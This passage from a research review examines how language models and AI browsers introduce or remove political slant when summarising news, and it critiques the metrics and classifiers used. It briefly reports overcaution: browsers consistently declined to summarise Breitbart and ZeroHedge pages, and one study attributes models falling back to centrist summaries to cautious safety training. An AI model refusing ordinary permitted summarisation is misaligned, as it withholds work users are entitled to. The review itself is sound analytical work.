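| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.84 | 41.07 |

AdvSumm made a big difference to both models, while back-translation made BART's score slightly worse. Gupta and colleagues count back-translation as a success, but they compare the back-translated BART with Flan-T5 instead of with ordinary BART. They write that Flan-T5 was consistently less biased on both tests, and suggest that learning to follow instructions helped it avoid bias. But without AdvSumm, Flan-T5 had a higher arousal score than BART.

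The size of the step, $\epsilon$, controls how much quality the model gives up. These are the results for Flan-T5:

| Step size $\epsilon$ | Arousal score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.26 | 44.81 |
| 0.001 | 2.75 | 44.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 41.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 14.52 |

A step of 0.001 reduced the arousal score by 16% with almost no loss of ROUGE-1. A step of 0.01 reduced it by 74% and lowered ROUGE-1 by 3.7 points, and Gupta and colleagues chose this as the best compromise. They apparently chose it on the same articles they used for the final results, but the differences are so large that this probably mattered little. A step of 0.1 gave the best arousal score, but the summaries lost most of their overlap with the reference.

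At 0.01 the overlap was much higher, but lost content could still account for part of the improvement. A summary's arousal score can fall because it uses the same emotive words as the reference, uses plainer words or contains less. Using the same emotive words would usually raise ROUGE, but ROUGE fell. Plainer wording and shorter text are both still possible explanations, and Gupta and colleagues do not report the length of the summaries.

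One of the paper's examples shows how much a short summary can lose. AdvSumm produced a title and an 18-word summary saying that a gunman attacked a church in Texas, "killing two people and wounding three others". The centrist report does not mention the three wounded, so the model invented them. The summary also omits a fact from the report's first sentence, that a member of the church's volunteer security team shot the gunman dead. One side of the American gun control debate would want to stress that fact, so leaving it out is arguably a kind of framing bias, though the arousal score does not measure it.

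Gupta and colleagues found that hallucination caused most of the remaining bias in AdvSumm's output, as in this example. If so, a method that made summaries more faithful to their source texts might also lower the arousal score.

They also give an example in which the score missed a difference in framing. The reference title is "Reports Say DACA Is Over", while the model wrote "Trump to End DACA", which puts the president's responsibility up front. The positive arousal score was still zero. The rest of the summary matched the reference word for word, including "undocumented immigrants". AllSides now avoids "undocumented", but because the word is in this reference, no model can lose points for using it here.

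### Other ways to train for neutrality

Bang, Lee and Fung (2023), in *Mitigating Framing Bias with Polarity Minimization Loss*, took a different approach. They trained BART to write the neutral summary and, at the same time, to turn left-wing reports into right-wing ones and the reverse. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{summary}}+\lambda L_{\text{polarity}},$$

where $L_{\text{polarity}}$ is the loss for converting one side's report into the other's and $\lambda$ sets its weight. They reason that a model has to learn what the two reports have in common before it can convert them in both directions. When they trained it in only one direction, the arousal score stayed above 2.3. With both directions, and with pairs of reports that had the fewest words in common, it fell from 2.53 to 1.78.

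Human judges broadly agreed with the score, finding the new model's summary less biased in 53% of comparisons and equally biased in 23%. But one of the paper's examples raises a doubt about what the model had learned. In June 2020, police used tear gas on protesters shortly before Donald Trump visited a church. The left-wing and centrist headlines both mention the tear gas, while the right-wing one reads "Pays Homage To Church Burned In Riots" in describing Trump's visit. The new model produced "Trump Visits Church Burned in George Floyd Protests." Bang and colleagues point out that this replaces "riots" with a milder word, but it also keeps the right-wing headline's choice of facts and leaves out the tear gas.

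Lei and Huang (2025), in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to give the model more information about the facts each side selects. Their program finds the events in each report and labels any moral judgement attached to them, such as "care" or "subversion". It then builds a graph that links the events within a report by time, cause and other relations, and marks which events appear in more than one report. The summariser receives the graph both as written tables and as a list of numbers that another network computes from it.

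They added the graph to Llama-2 and to LED, a model designed for long texts. The table compares the results with those of the other methods. BLEU is another measure of overlap with the reference, so its values are not comparable with ROUGE-1 values.

| Method | Model | Arousal score | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSumm | BART | 2.09 → 0.92 | ROUGE-1 45.9 → 43.0 |
| AdvSumm | Flan-T5 | 3.26 → 0.84 | ROUGE-1 44.8 → 41.1 |
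| Polarity loss | BART, title first | 2.53 → 1.78 | BLEU 12.1 → 9.3 |
| Event graph | LED | 2.45 → 1.97 | ROUGE-1 40.3 → 43.0 |
| Event graph | Llama-2 | 2.81 → 2.46 | ROUGE-1 42.3 → 45.1 |

The event graph had the smallest effect on arousal, but it was the only method that also brought the summaries closer to the reference, so reducing bias doesn't have to lower quality. The two improvements are related, though. A word that matches the reference counts towards ROUGE but not towards the arousal score, so any method that brings a summary closer to the reference tends to improve both.

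Most of the fall in Llama-2's arousal score came from the moral labels, which alone brought it to 2.51. Lei and Huang say that their approach outperforms earlier methods, but their table includes only the weakest version of the polarity loss, which scored 2.48. The best version scored 1.78, lower than any score they achieved.

The graph improved Llama-2's summary of news about Trump's 2017 travel ban but didn't prevent a factual error. Without the graph, the summary repeated a left-wing report's language about a "constitutional check" and left out the main news, that a court had refused to reinstate the ban. With the graph, the summary dropped the phrase and included the refusal, but wrongly attributed the earlier block to the same court. A judge in Seattle had blocked the ban, and an appeals court in San Francisco had refused to reinstate it.

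Lei and Huang also asked people to rate the summaries, and the ratings suggest that the arousal score exaggerates differences in bias. GPT-4's summaries had an arousal score of 5.34, more than twice the 2.53 of Lee and colleagues' title-first model, but people rated the two fairly similarly for loaded wording (81 and 86 out of 100, where higher is better). The ratings differed much more on how well the summaries covered the content of the reports, with 97 for GPT-4 and 68 for the title-first model. The percentages imply only about 40 judgements per model, enough to establish the difference in content but not the small one in wording.

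*Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared emotive wording across the reports in the AllSides collection. The average arousal score was 7.52 for left-wing reports, 7.42 for right-wing ones and 7.29 for centrist ones. Only the difference between left and centre, about 3%, was statistically significant. Because openly partisan reports score only slightly higher than centrist ones, halving a summary's score does not necessarily halve its slant.

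Liu and colleagues propose a training method that puts more emphasis on political direction. It penalises a summary whose encoding is closer to left-wing articles than to right-wing ones, or the reverse:

$$L_{\text{distance}}=\left|\cos(\text{left},\text{summary})-\cos(\text{right},\text{summary})\right|.$$

A second penalty pulls the summary towards the expert-written reference and away from partisan reports. The left and right encodings are averages over articles from a separate collection, so they represent each side's writing in general rather than its coverage of the same event. As with the similarity scores Zhang, Mao and Cambria used, the midpoint between left and right isn't necessarily neutral.

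### Models in general use

Most current chat models have only a decoder, which reads the source text and writes the summary with the same layers. AdvSumm alters the numbers that pass from the encoder to the decoder, so it would have to be modified to work on these models. Gupta and colleagues suggest altering the numbers between the decoder's layers instead, but they have not tried it.

Other kinds of training do work on decoder-only models, as Lei and Huang showed with Llama-2. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) introduces FairPO, which makes pairs of summaries by altering the set of source documents and trains the model to prefer the fairer summary in each pair. In ratings by another language model, the summaries were about as fluent, relevant and accurate as before, whereas prompting for fairness made them significantly worse. Developers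 who can't retrain a model still have to rely on prompts, such as the four that *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tries on Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

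## Political balance when many articles are summarised together

A summary of several outlets' reports of one event can draw more on some outlets than on others. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 open models, which anyone can download, on sets of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Even when the sets contained equal numbers of articles from each group, a classifier labelled most of the summaries' sentences as left-wing or right-wing and few as centrist. However, the classifier does badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, and the researchers do not report running it on the original articles. The shortage of centrist labels may therefore come from the classifier rather than the summaries.

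### FairNews and its five measures

The articles come from All the News 2.0, which contains 2.7 million articles from 27 American publications. Software grouped articles into events if they appeared within three days of each other and used similar words. The researchers looked through the groups for overlaps. They gave each article its outlet's AllSides rating, counting "lean left" as left and "lean right" as right, and kept only events with at least one article from each side and fewer than 5,000 words in total.

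The finished dataset, FairNews, has 742 articles on 181 events. Of these events, 75 have exactly three articles, one from each side, and 57 have four. The larger sets lean left because most of their extra articles come from left-wing outlets.

Unlike NeuS, FairNews has no neutral reference summaries, so the researchers compared each summary with its source texts or with a fixed ideal.

| Measure | Name in the paper | How it works | Better score |
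|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences | Neutralisation | Share of sentences that are neither positive nor negative | Higher |
| Equal shares | Equal Fairness | Label each sentence left, centre or right, then subtract the smallest share from the largest | Lower |
| Matching shares | Ratio Fairness | Label the whole summary, then compare the classifier's confidence in each label with the outlets' shares of the source texts | Lower |
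| Names kept | Entity Coverage | Share of the people, organisations and other names in the source texts that also appear in the summary | Higher |
| Sentiment towards names | Entity Sentiment Similarity | For the two most frequent names, compare the mix of positive, neutral and negative sentences in the source texts and the summary | Lower |

The third and fifth measures use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one set of shares into another. Moving 10% from left to centre costs 0.1, and moving it from left to right costs 0.2. If the source texts have shares $L$, $C$ and $R$ and the summary has $L'$, $C'$ and $R'$, the distance is

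$$W=|L-L'|+|R-R'|.$$

Researchers studying gender bias were divided over two standards of fairness, equal shares and matching shares, and a summary can meet one but fail the other. Suppose that six articles cover the Eastbrook vote, three from left-wing outlets, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-wing outlet. The table shows the scores of three possible 12-sentence summaries, assuming that the classifier's confidence in each label equals that label's share of the sentences.

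| Left, centre and right sentences | Equal shares | Matching shares |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first summary is perfect if each side should get equal space, although one right-wing article then gets as much space as three left-wing ones. The second is perfect if a summary should match the political balance of its source texts. The third reverses that balance, but its equal-shares score is the same as the second's.

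A classifier's confidence in a label does not measure how much of the text fits that label. For example, 90% confidence that a summary is right-wing does not mean that 90% of its content is right-wing. With a useless classifier that gave every text a probability of one third for each label, every summary of a balanced set would get a perfect matching score.

### What the models produced

The left, centre and right columns below show the results for balanced sets of articles, where an even split would be a third in each column. The last two columns cover all 181 events.

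| Model | Left | Centre | Right | Equal shares | Matching shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 21% | 38% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 7% | 63% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27% | 18% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 9% | 66% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 1B | 31% | 20% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 3B | 37% | 6% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 7% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
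| Llama 3 70B | 38% | 5% | 56% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 54% | 7% | 39% | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 4% | 48% | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 8% | 48% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 46% | 6% | 49% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 22% | 51% | 0.50 | 0.59 |

By this count, all 13 models had too little centrist content and more than a third right-wing content. Eight also had more than a third left-wing content. The equal-shares scores overstate the bias, because even a fair program would rarely score zero. In a 12-sentence summary where each sentence is equally likely to get any of the three labels, the gap between the largest and smallest shares averages about 0.28.

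On the other measures, 36% to 53% of the sentences were neutral, and the summaries kept only 7% to 10% of the names. The low share of names is less concerning because most summaries were 250 to 400 words long and the articles could contain dozens of names.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi conclude that mid-sized models are often the fairest. Gemma 12B scored best in its family on four of the five measures but last on matching shares. Llama 8B also led its family on four. The Qwen results are less clear. The 7B model was best at preserving sentiment and tied for first on names kept, while the 72B model led on equal shares and neutral sentences but was worst on matching shares.

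The conclusion rests partly on which model fills the largest area of a five-sided chart, and that area depends on the order of the measures around it. The Llama models also come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so they differ in more than size. The results still show that a larger model isn't reliably fairer.

The order of the articles seemed to make no difference. The researchers compared a random order with orders that put a left-wing, centrist or right-wing article first, and none of their 195 tests was significant. That is suspicious, since about ten should have passed the 5% threshold by chance. The tests may have treated summaries of the same event as unrelated, so differences between events could have hidden small effects of order. The average effect was tiny, though (a Cohen's $d$ of 0.06), so a large effect is unlikely in sets this short.

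### Is the tilt in the summaries or in the scorer?

The political labels come from Bucket Research's *PoliticalBiasBERT* (2023), a version of the language model BERT fine-tuned on politically biased texts. Its developers published no accuracy figure for it. They cite the AllSides articles that Baly and colleagues collected, but there is good reason to doubt that a classifier learns to recognise political slant from those articles.

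When Baly and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the articles themselves, it labelled 80% of articles correctly if their outlet was in its training data and 37% if it wasn't. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 42% of the time. BERT could also pick an article's publisher from 73 outlets with 80% accuracy, so it had mostly learned to recognise outlets' house styles, which summaries by Gemma or Llama don't have.

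Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested Bucket Research's political-leaning classifier on 12 collections of texts. Its F1 score was 57 out of 100 on the articles it was trained on and between 22 and 50 on the other collections. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33. The classifier scored lowest on statements written by GPT-4, which averaged 11 words and are probably the closest match to single sentences from a summary.

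Another problem is that a single sentence, such as "The judge will give her decision in March", may have no political leaning, but the classifier has to label it left, centre or right. "Centre" is also wrong, because in the training data it means politically centrist rather than non-political.

The obvious check is to run the classifier on the source texts. Rickman rejected a sentiment classifier for care records after a similar check. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi ran their sentiment classifier on the news articles and found the summaries slightly less neutral than the articles. They report no such check for the political classifier, and instead compared its labels for the summaries with AllSides' ratings of the outlets.

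If the classifier labelled only 10% of the sentences in a balanced set of articles as centrist, a faithful summary would also have about 10%, and Gemma 12B's 18% would be a drift towards the centre. A later audit of web browsers' summaries found such a drift. Without knowing the centrist share of the original articles, we can't tell whether the models removed centrist content or the classifier rarely recognises it.

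The two scores also conflict, which suggests a problem with the classifier. When an event has one article from each side, equal shares and shares that match the sources are both a third for each side, so a model that does well on one score should do well on the other. Across the 13 models, however, the scores had a correlation of −0.74, so models with more equal shares tended to match the source texts less well. The researchers call this an inherent trade-off, but it seems more likely that the classifier behaves differently on single sentences, which it labels for the first score, than on whole summaries, which it labels for the second.

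Differences between models are better evidence, because the same classifier labelled their summaries of the same articles. It labelled 66% of Gemma 27B's content right-wing, compared with 39% of Qwen 1.5B's. The two models' summaries must differ, but the difference could be in style rather than politics.

A better classifier would only partly solve this. Volf and Simko trained new classifiers on a mix of many kinds of text and tested them on collections they had left out of training. The best averaged 66 but scored 46 on the short GPT-4 statements.

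### Four prompts and a judge

The researchers then tried to make the summaries fairer by changing the instructions. The last column of the table shows how far ROUGE-1 fell for Llama 8B with the articles in random order. ROUGE-1 here measures overlap with the source texts because there are no reference summaries.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | Fall in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Separate facts from opinions, balance the perspectives and favour no political position | 0.9 |
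| Persona | "You are an unbiased summarisation assistant" | 1.4 |
| Structured | Identify the different sides, acknowledge one-sided articles and summarise them in proportion, and add no opinions | 0.7 |
| Reference | Represent each article in proportion and preserve its sentiment, given its publisher's name and political leaning | 3.8 |

No prompt worked on every measure. The structured prompt gave the steadiest results across the three families but did the least to make sentences neutral. The reference prompt made sentences the most neutral, but its summaries overlapped least with the articles. Summaries tended to keep fewer names under all four prompts. A model can avoid taking sides by saying less about who was involved, and the arousal score has the same weakness.

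The ROUGE figures for the prompts need explaining, because the published scores for seven of the Llama and Qwen models fall by exactly 3.8 points with the reference prompt in each of the four article orders. These models choose their words partly at random, so 28 separate runs should not produce identical falls. The fairness results for the prompts are hard to check because they appear only in charts.

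The other remedy was to have a judge choose the fairest summary. The largest model in each family compared its family's summaries in pairs, and the summary with the most wins became the final one. This improved equal shares for the Llama family and left its other scores about the same. It improved matching shares for Gemma but worsened most of its other scores, and it hardly changed Qwen's scores.

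The researchers suspect that Gemma's judge was too small to follow the instructions well, but the instructions were also contradictory. The judge had to reward both equal representation of all viewpoints and emphasis that matches the source texts, and no summary can do both for an event with three left-wing articles and one right-wing one. A judge also can only choose among the summaries it receives, so it can't restore a fact that all of them leave out.

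### Sentiment towards named people

Neither the prompts nor the judge did much to preserve the articles' sentiment towards named people. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi suggest that models store this sentiment too deeply for prompts to change, but they did not test that.

The measure itself may be part of the explanation. Suppose that half of the articles' sentences about a senator are negative and half are neutral, and that the summary contains three sentences about her. Three sentences cannot be split evenly, so the summary cannot match the articles exactly. If the program picked the three at random, the distance would average 0.25, compared with the models' averages of 0.28 to 0.34. The distance would be smaller for people whom the articles treat almost entirely neutrally, but some of it will remain however good the prompt is.

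The paper's example of Rudy Giuliani raises another doubt. Giuliani, then Donald Trump's lawyer, objected when a judge sent Trump's former campaign chairman Paul Manafort to jail. The classifier rated the articles 93% neutral about Giuliani, but rated half of the summary's mentions of him negative. One of those mentions says only that Giuliani criticised the judge's decision. This reports his criticism of someone else, and a reader who agreed with him might think better of him for it. The articles had quoted him at length, including the line "You put a guy in jail if he's trying to kill witnesses". The summary's plainer wording made it more neutral overall than the articles (44% against 38%), but also hid how inflammatory he had been.

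### Tweets and polarising issues

Researchers had already found political imbalance in summaries of opinions. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, gave nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 sets of 20 political tweets that were evenly split, 75% left-wing or 75% right-wing. If $T_L$ and $T_R$ are the left and right shares of the tweets, and $S_L$ and $S_R$ those of the summary, their score is

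$$\frac{(T_L-T_R)-(S_L-S_R)}{2}=T_L-S_L.$$

A negative score means that the summary leans further left than the tweets, whereas the FairNews scores don't show a direction. Most models did fairly well when the tweets were evenly split or mostly left-wing, but all nine under-represented the right when the tweets were mostly right-wing. In that case the smaller BART model scored −0.23, so its summaries were 52% right-wing instead of 75%. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of tweets reduced the right-wing share to 29%, while fine-tuning with adapters raised it to 64%. However, adapters made the smallest T5 model worse than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the advantage of adapters shrank when the fine-tuning data covered a single topic.

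Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, asked four models to summarise 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, immigration, healthcare and LGBTQ+ rights. The models wrote one version with no political instructions, one aligned with the Democrats and one aligned with the Republicans. Several of the models showed a liberal bias in the version with no political instructions. In FairNews, ten of the 13 models leaned more to the right than to the left. The models, articles and scorers differ between the two studies, so the conflict doesn't show which result is wrong, but it is a reason not to generalise from either.

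### Scoring with a rubric

Instead of a small classifier, researchers can give a large language model a rubric, a list of faults with instructions for scoring each one. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) applies this to chat answers. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults:

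- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst overall scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o (lower is better), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions affected the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones.

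Two of these faults apply directly to summaries. The Eastbrook summary about an attack on the vulnerable has both, since it states an opinion without attributing it to anyone and covers one side more than the other. A grader that also used the source text could detect the missing saving, whereas PoliticalBiasBERT processes only the summary.

OpenAI also wrote model answers to the questions, and even these did not score zero. Their scores show roughly what a good answer gets. The FairNews scores have no such baseline.

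In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues (2026) transcribed 100 videos of US Congress proceedings, mostly five to ten minutes long, and asked five models for 100-word summaries. Qwen-3-32B then used a rubric to grade each summary from 1 to 5 on how well it covered the content, whether it added anything false, how clearly it was argued and whether it endorsed a partisan view.

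With neutral instructions, the models averaged 4.24 out of 5 for political neutrality, with scores from 3.64 for Phi-4-mini to 4.66 for Llama 3 8B. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 4.40, so again the larger model was not more neutral. These grades don't show which side a summary favoured. A summary can also leave out one party's best argument without endorsing anyone, and under this rubric that omission would lower the coverage score, if any.

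A rubric's results also depend on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's usual grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 on 250 prompts about politics. The two graders' scores for even-handedness differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Panchagnula and colleagues used only one grader and have not yet compared its scores with human scores, but they plan to survey experts.

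## Political slant in browsers' news summaries

Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet can each summarise the news article that a user has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) compared 41,331 of these summaries with their source texts and found that the browsers removed political slant more often than they added it. This seems to conflict with the FairNews results, in which a classifier labelled most of the summaries' content left-wing or right-wing. The main reason is probably that the two studies used different scorers.

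### How the audit worked

Xia and colleagues chose 15 American outlets, five on the left (such as MSNBC), five in the centre (such as Reuters) and five on the right (such as Fox News). They sampled 1,000 political articles from each, published between January 2024 and June 2025. In early 2026, a program opened every article in all three browsers, requested the default summary and saved the result. This tests the summaries users get, whereas most earlier studies sent articles to a model with the researchers' own instructions. All three browsers produced a usable summary for 13,777 of the articles. The researchers also considered Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages.

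GPT-5.2 rated each article and each summary from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), with 0 for texts that were centrist or had no slant. It was instructed to judge the author's framing, tone and evaluative language, and to ignore the politics of views the author only quoted or described. It separately rated each text as negative, neutral or positive towards Democrats and towards Republicans.

To validate the ratings, two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. They agreed with each other about slant in 79% of cases, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them in 80%. Its agreement was 92% for stance towards Democrats and 82% for stance towards Republicans. High agreement is easier to reach here because most political news is neutral by these measures. If the sample resembled the full set, a scorer that called every text neutral would have been right about 67% of the time on slant,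 83% on stance towards Democrats and 69% on stance towards Republicans. Most of GPT-5.2's errors on slant were by one point on the scale.

### How much slant the browsers removed

The table shows how often a summary was less slanted, or less favourable or hostile to a party, than its article.

| Type of article | Number | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
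| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 33% |
| Praises Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Criticises Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33% |
| Praises Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41% |
| Criticises Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 23% |

Neutral articles got neutral summaries 94.7% of the time, so 5.3% of their summaries, or about one in 19, gained a slant. Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 2.6%, which may be the average of the rates for gaining a left-wing slant and a right-wing one, since half of 5.3 is 2.65. The paper's overall figure for softened articles, 30.8%, is also an average of the left and right rates. But any neutral article could have gained either slant, so the two rates for neutral articles should be added, giving 5.3%.

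Some of these changes must be scoring errors. If GPT-5.2 wrongly labels a neutral article right-leaning and then labels its summary correctly, the summary appears to have lost a slant that was never there. The opposite mistake makes a summary appear to gain one. If such errors are equally common in articles and summaries, they cancel out in the totals, which makes the totals a safer guide:

| Texts labelled | Articles | Comet | Chrome | Edge |
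|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or far left | 2,919 | 2,666 | 2,294 | 2,182 |
| Right or far right | 2,477 | 2,469 | 2,133 | 1,292 |
| All slanted texts | 5,396 | 5,135 | 4,427 | 3,474 |
| Change | – | −5% | −18% | −36% |

By this count, Edge removed a lot of slant, Chrome removed some and Comet removed very little. Comet softened 19% of right-leaning articles, but the number of right-leaning texts hardly changed, so about as many summaries must have moved into that group as out of it. Xia and colleagues describe the reduction in bias as consistent across browsers; bias did fall in each browser's summaries, but by different amounts.

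When summaries of neutral articles were slanted, they usually leaned the same way as the outlet, which scoring errors could also explain. For neutral articles from right-wing outlets, 9% of the summaries leaned right and 1% leaned left. For those from left-wing outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlet may influence the browser, or that the articles differ in ways the labels miss. The second explanation doesn't require the browser to be biased, because a Fox News article labelled neutral is more likely than a Reuters one to have a right-wing slant that the scorer overlooked.

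The results also varied by topic. On immigration, the browsers softened 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones, and gave 10% of neutral articles a left-wing slant and 2% a right-wing one. On Israel and the Middle East, they softened left-leaning articles more often (45%) than right-leaning ones (33%).

The summaries were mostly accurate. On average, GPT-5.5 judged 82.8% of a summary's sentences to be supported by the article and 2.5% to be contradicted by it, and could not verify the remaining 14.7%. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences (88%) and Chrome's the lowest (77%). Accuracy hardly differed between left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Nine of the 90 summaries checked by hand contained an invented claim. Attribution errors, such as merging two people's statements and crediting both people with both, were more common.

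### Why criticism of Republicans survived

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles with their summaries and concluded that the articles are at least part of the reason. Praise often consists of positive wording and one-sided quotes, which a summary can easily drop, while criticism tends to be part of the story. They also found that articles critical of Republicans usually focus on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that praises Republicans.

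If praise were generally easier to drop, the browsers should also have toned down praise of Democrats more often than criticism of them. Only Chrome did, and the average difference was under two percentage points. The side themes could be hiding the effect by making criticism of Democrats unusually easy to drop as well. In support of this, Xia and colleagues report that 27% of the articles critical of Democrats also praise Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans also praise Democrats.

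That overlap is too small to explain the gap by itself. Let $a$ be the softening rate for articles that criticise one party and praise the other, and $b$ the rate for articles that only criticise. To produce the observed averages, the rates would have to satisfy

$$0.27a+0.73b=33.3\%,\qquad 0.14a+0.86b=22.6\%,$$

which gives $a=93\%$ and $b=11\%$. It is hard to believe that the browsers softened nearly all the mixed articles and so few of the others.

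The results by topic support their explanation better. Xia and colleagues estimated how the odds of softening depend on an article's topic, controlling for the browser, the outlet and the article's length. The odds of softening the stance towards Republicans were lowest in reports of Donald Trump's legal cases, at about one seventh of the odds for miscellaneous topics. A summary of a criminal trial can hardly leave out the charges, however neutral its wording. Chrome and Comet also toned down praise of the two parties at nearly the same rate, so the asymmetry in those browsers comes from criticism, as expected if their explanation is right.

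Unlike the other browsers, Edge toned down praise of Republicans more often than praise of Democrats (53% of cases against 37%). It also softened right-leaning articles more often than left-leaning ones, by 19 percentage points. The articles can't explain this, because the other browsers summarised the same ones and showed no such gap. The right-leaning group contained more extreme articles (199 rated far right, against 15 rated far left), but even if Edge had softened every far-right article, that would account for only about 5 of the 19 points.

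Edge usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes wrote "neutral" instead of "concise". It did this for 6.6% of articles that praised Republicans and 1.9% of those that praised Democrats. The "neutral" wording is too rare to explain the gap, but it is further evidence that Edge handled the two kinds of article differently. Xia and colleagues accept that this may be a real bias.

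### Summaries written to a requested slant

Models can also write slanted summaries when asked. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,000 news articles, split equally among left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Each model wrote four summaries of about 100 words or word pieces: one instructed to be faithful, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table shows how often its label matched the request.

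| Model | Left requested | Centre requested | Right requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72% | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 91% | 7% |
| Phi 4 mini | 17% | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12% | 89% | 7% |

When a summary missed the requested slant, Gemini usually labelled it centre rather than the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training makes models cautious. Grok 4 was by far the most willing to write with a slant, which they link to the stated aim of its maker, Elon Musk's xAI, to avoid needless refusals. They did not test either explanation, and the smaller models may just be worse at following the instruction.

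Gemini, which scored the summaries, tends to choose "centre" too often, as did all the other commercial models when the nine models labelled a separate set of 12,000 full articles. This tendency could make a mildly slanted summary look neutral. But it can't explain the differences between models, because Gemini recognised the slant in nearly all of Grok's left-leaning summaries. The other models' summaries must have been milder, at least by Gemini's standard. It is less clear why every model did worse on right-leaning requests, since Gemini may be less likely to recognise a right-wing slant.

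The results for faithful summaries are weak evidence about any political drift. Gemini's label matched the outlet's rating for at most 44% of them. But even with the full articles, the best of the nine models matched the outlet's rating only 48% of the time, so the label would often have differed from the rating even if the summary had changed nothing. Grok also had the highest score here, but only by about a percentage point. Its compliance with requests for slanted summaries doesn't show that its ordinary summaries are more slanted than other models'.

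### Why FairNews points the other way

The browser audit and the test by Kennedy and colleagues differ in almost every respect from *When Bigger Isn't Better*, which found too little centrist content in the FairNews summaries.

| | Browser audit | Requested slants | FairNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | One article | One article | At least three articles, from left, centre and right |
| Models | Those in Chrome, Edge and Comet | Nine, from Phi 4 mini to GPT-5 | 13 versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 |
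| Instruction | The browser's default | Faithful, centrist, left or right | Combine the documents in a comprehensive summary |
| Scorer | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | PoliticalBiasBERT |
| Labelled centre | 63% to 75% of summaries | 89% to 97% of those meant to be centrist | 4% to 22% of the content |

The source texts could affect a summary's slant. A model that combines several articles has to choose what to include, and it might pick the most striking claim from each side. *Fair or Framed?* offers some support for this. Seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from sets of opinions on 31 topics, and the articles were rarely neutral even when the opinions were evenly balanced. In about a third of quotations, the models changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view. However, the source texts were short statements of opinion, which contain far less neutral material than news reports.

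The models are a less likely explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B appears in both FairNews and the test by Kennedy and colleagues. PoliticalBiasBERT labelled 54% of Llama's FairNews content right-wing, although Llama was not prompted for any slant. In the other test, Gemini labelled only 7% of Llama's summaries right-wing when it was prompted for a right-wing slant. The articles also differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

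The difference between the scorers therefore best explains the differing results. GPT-5.2 had instructions to label a text without any slant as centre, whereas PoliticalBiasBERT has no suitable label for such a text and does poorly outside its training data. Running both scorers on both sets of summaries and on the original articles would settle the question. Until then, the FairNews figures are weak evidence that models add partisan content, and the browser audit is better evidence that they usually don't when they summarise a single article.

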